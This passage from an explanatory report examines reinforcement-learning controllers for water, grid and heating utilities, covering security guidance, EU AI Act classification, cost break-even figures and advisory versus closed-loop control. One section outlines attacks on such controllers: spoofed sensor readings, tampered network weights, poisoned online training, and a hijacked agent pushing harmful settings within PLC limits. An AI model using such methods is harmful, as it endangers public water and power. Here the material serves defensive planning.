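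Koster (2025), in *Advancing Power Grid Decision-Making*, criticises GridOptions and similar tools for communicating in only one direction. An operator may reject a plan because of repair work at a substation, but the tool does not use that reason to improve its next plan. Koster argues for software that exchanges feedback with its users. An RL agent could in principle learn from such feedback, although RLCore's agent does not learn directly from overrides.

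### A path to the equipment

When a system runs in closed loop, the main security problem is the command path to the equipment, because an attacker who takes over the software can use that path to operate pumps or breakers. *CISA and Partners Publish Guidance* (2025), a notice from WaterISAC, the US water sector's security body, warns that attackers increasingly target industrial control systems.

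Learning software also gives attackers new methods. They could falsify a sensor reading so that a sound policy takes the wrong action. They could also alter the neural network, and an engineer would have trouble spotting the change because the network is a long list of numbers. If the agent keeps learning while it runs the plant, false readings can corrupt its training, and the damage remains after the sensor is repaired.

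The most relevant official advice is *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*, which the US cybersecurity agency CISA and its Australian counterpart published in December 2025 with agencies from five other countries. Operational technology is the hardware and software that monitors and controls physical equipment. The advice is voluntary and covers RL along with other kinds of machine learning.

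CISA and its partners prefer designs in which the plant sends data out and the AI system has no permanent connection back in. This suits advisory mode, where staff enter any changes themselves, and a utility can enforce it with hardware that physically lets data travel in only one direction. Closed-loop control, however, needs a way for commands to reach the equipment. The agencies advise utilities to limit active control by AI without a human in the loop, because problems can escalate before operators notice them, but they do not rule it out.

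One solution is to run the policy on a computer inside the plant's own network, as RLCore says its software does. Commands then don't have to cross the internet, but the supplier still needs a controlled way to deliver a retrained policy. The agencies suggest asking suppliers whether their products work without a continuous internet connection and whether the operator can switch off the AI features. They also recommend having conventional automation or manual control as a fallback, and logging the software's actions under its own identity so that investigators can tell them from an operator's.

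Limits in the plant's PLC can contain an attack as well as an agent's error. Suppose a PLC accepts chemical doses between 10 and 30 milligrams per litre and lets the agent change the dose by at most 1 milligram per litre every five minutes. An attacker with full control of the agent would need 100 minutes to bring the dose from the top of the range to the bottom, which gives time for an alarm to sound and an operator to respond. But 10 milligrams per litre may be right for clear water and dangerous for cloudy water. An attacker will look for the most harmful setting within the limits, so fixed limits that are adequate for an agent working normally may be too loose for a hijacked one. Slowing commands down is less practical on a grid, where opening a few breakers can cause overloads within seconds.

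High-voltage grids in the United States and much of Canada are also subject to binding security standards from the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC). These require utilities to control electronic access to important control systems and to authorise and document changes to those systems' software. The rule on software changes is straightforward to apply to a policy that changes twice a year, but much harder to apply to an agent that updates itself every night, because someone has to decide which updates count as software changes.

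CISA and its partners note that most international technical standards for AI address ordinary office and internet systems. They also warn that AI may not meet the strict safety standards that industrial plants require. A utility buying an RL controller therefore has no simple certificate to ask for and must do much of the checking itself.

### When the EU AI Act applies

The EU's AI Act imposes extra duties on "high-risk" systems, which include safety components in the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. Software that only saves energy is normally exempt, but this depends on what could happen if it fails.

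In July 2026, the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) amended the definition of a safety component. A component now qualifies if its intended purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to people's health and safety or to property, or if its failure or malfunction endangers them. The amendment excludes systems used solely for non-safety aspects of efficiency, automation or performance optimisation, unless their failure would endanger health and safety.

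The second test matters for an agent that doses coagulant at a drinking-water plant. Its purpose may be to save chemicals rather than to keep people safe, but if it fails and sets the dose too low, the water can be poorly disinfected and could make people ill.

Whether an agent counts as a safety component may depend on the rest of the plant. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) advise considering whether a backup system could prevent the harm. Independent monitors that stop the supply when the water is unsafe can therefore reduce the legal burden as well as limit technical failures, because they would make it easier to argue that the agent is not a safety component.

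Under the draft, the rules apply only to utilities that their national government has designated as critical entities under a separate EU directive. The directive covers drinking water, wastewater, district heating and cooling, and most of the electricity and gas sectors, but a small waterworks may never be designated. A utility does not have to tell its suppliers whether it has been designated and can instead require compliance in the purchase contract.

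The table applies the amended definition and the draft to some typical controllers, assuming a designated utility. These are inferences, not official rulings.

| Software | Safety component? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Chooses when to heat a storage tank, with separate temperature cut-outs | Probably not | Saves money, and other equipment prevents harm |
| Doses drinking water, with independent monitoring and shut-off | Probably not | The backup could prevent harm |
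| Doses drinking water without such a backup | Probably | Failure could endanger health |
| Switches power lines automatically to relieve overloads | Probably | Protects equipment from damage |
| Recommends switching to an operator | Unclear | The Commission's examples point both ways |

The last case is unclear because GridOptions resembles both a program that the European Commission treats as high-risk and one that it does not. The first detects anomalies in grid data to help with decisions about load distribution and stability, and it is high-risk even though it only supports those decisions. The second warns a control centre of a likely outage. It is not high-risk because the operator decides what to do and the grid has other safeguards.

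These guidelines could still change. The Commission published them in May 2026, before the amendment's wording was final, and according to Secure Privacy, a compliance-software company, the Commission promised to adopt the final version by the end of the year. The *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (European Commission, 2026) are also not binding and leave any authoritative interpretation to the EU's Court of Justice.

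The provider of a high-risk controller must manage risks throughout the controller's life, use suitable data for training and testing, and write detailed technical documentation. The controller must record logs, be accurate and secure, and allow people to supervise and stop it. The provider must also monitor its performance after it enters service. The utility must follow the instructions, assign competent staff to oversee the controller, and retain its logs. A utility that builds its own controller takes on both sets of duties.

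None of this bans closed-loop control. Under the Act, a person must be able to intervene but doesn't have to approve every command. For RL, the data requirement may be harder to meet, because a provider that trained its agent in a simulator would presumably have to show that the simulator represents the plant well enough.

The duties for utility controllers apply from 2 December 2027. Systems already in service by then are exempt unless their design changes significantly, but systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. The 2030 deadline could matter for town-owned waterworks and heating networks. Whether retraining an agent counts as a significant design change is less clear. Replacing its reward function or giving it control of more equipment seems more likely to count than updating it with another winter's data.

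### What a controller has to earn

Even a legal, secure and popular controller has to pay for itself. Mills (2026), in *EU AI Act High-Risk Deadline Extended to 2027*, reports a European Commission estimate of €23,850 to €40,400 for compliance per system, for certain high-risk systems. The other figures in this example are assumptions:

- Building the simulator, training the agent and connecting it to the plant takes 12 months of an engineer's time, at €10,000 a month.
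- Security work, hardware and a field trial cost another €60,000.
- Retraining, checking and support cost €40,000 a year.
- The controller lasts five years, with no interest and no resale value.

The initial cost is €180,000, or €36,000 a year. With upkeep, the controller costs €76,000 a year. If B is the yearly bill for the energy and chemicals that it can influence, C the initial cost, T the lifetime in years and M the yearly upkeep, the saving needed to break even is

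s = (C/T + M) / B

| Yearly bill | Saving needed to break even | Yearly result if it saves 5% | Yearly result if it saves 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| €250,000 | 30.4% | −€63,500 | −€51,000 |
| €1 million | 7.6% | −€26,000 | +€24,000 |
| €5 million | 1.5% | +€174,000 | +€424,000 |

At a utility with a bill of €1 million, a controller that saves 10% in simulation but only 5% in the field makes a loss instead of the expected profit. At a large utility, a 5% saving is still clearly profitable. A small waterworks cannot recover the cost with any saving that is plausible given the field trials.

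Compliance with the AI Act changes these results only slightly, and matters far less than engineering and upkeep. A compliance cost of about €32,000, the middle of the Commission's range, spread over five years, raises the break-even saving at the medium-sized utility from 7.6% to 8.2%.

This gives suppliers an advantage, because they can reuse most of their software. If reuse cut the initial cost to €60,000 and upkeep to €25,000, the medium-sized utility would break even at 3.7%, but the small one would still need 14.8%. These figures exclude the supplier's profit and hold only if plants are similar enough for the software to need little adjustment.

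A utility may also gain more by improving its existing rules than by adopting RL. Suppose an engineer spends two months on the rules, at a cost of €20,000, and saves 3% of a €1 million annual bill. If the new rules need no extra upkeep, the utility gains a net €26,000 a year, slightly more than from an RL controller that saves 10%. CISA and its partners advise utilities to check whether an established technique would meet their needs before they choose AI.

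The plant manager who approves the controller may weigh its savings and risks differently from the company. If the controller saves €24,000 a year, the manager probably receives none of the money but will have to explain any contaminated water or cold homes. CISA and its partners state that humans remain responsible for functional safety. A manager with that responsibility can reasonably refuse a small average saving that comes with a poorly understood risk.

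### Permanent advice or closed loop?

Having operators review the software's recommendations before acting on them is worthwhile if they can recognise bad ones. In a hypothetical example, a program makes 100 recommendations, of which 95 would each save €20 and five would each cause €300 of damage. Operators follow 65 of the 100, the same share as in Tucson's wastewater trial.

| Who decides | Result |
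|---|---|
| Software acts on all 100 | +€400 |
| Operators follow 65, chosen without regard to quality | +€260 on average |
| Operators follow 65 good ones and reject all five bad ones | +€1,300 |

Skilled operators more than triple the gain, but operators who can't tell good recommendations from bad reduce it because they also reject good ones. If each bad recommendation caused only €30 of damage, however, closed-loop operation would earn €1,750, more than operators would earn even with perfect judgement, because they would still ignore 30 good recommendations.

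The case for keeping software permanently in advisory mode is therefore strongest where decisions are infrequent and mistakes can be serious, as in planning the next day's grid layout. Operators have time to study the options and can apply knowledge the software lacks. The software needs no connection to the equipment, and operators stay in practice at making the decisions themselves in case it fails.

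But operators may approve recommendations without properly checking them. CISA and its partners warn that staff can rely too heavily on AI and lose the skills to work without it. An operator who has accepted 500 sensible recommendations in a row may hardly read the next one. The utility would then have most of the risks of closed-loop operation while still paying for the operator's time. Spending 30 seconds checking a recommendation every five minutes takes about 876 hours a year, which at €50 an hour costs nearly €44,000. For the medium-sized utility above, this raises the break-even saving from 7.6% to 12%.

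Closed-loop operation makes more sense for frequent, small adjustments that are easy to reverse, such as heating setpoints. People cannot usefully check hundreds of these a day, and a fallback can limit the harm from mistakes. The results are also easier to attribute to the software.

The main long-term drawback of leaving control to a reinforcement learning agent is that operators lose practice. If the agent runs the plant all year, the staff who have to take over in an emergency may not have run it for months. A utility could schedule regular days under the old controls, with operators in charge. This would give up part of the saving, but it would keep staff in practice and provide fresh baseline data for checking whether the agent is still worth its upkeep.

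The choice can differ between actions. A utility could let an agent change a heating network's flow temperature by up to 2 °C on its own and require approval for anything larger. If 95% of its decisions fell within that range, an agent that acts every five minutes would need approval about 14 times a day instead of 288, so operators could give each request proper attention.
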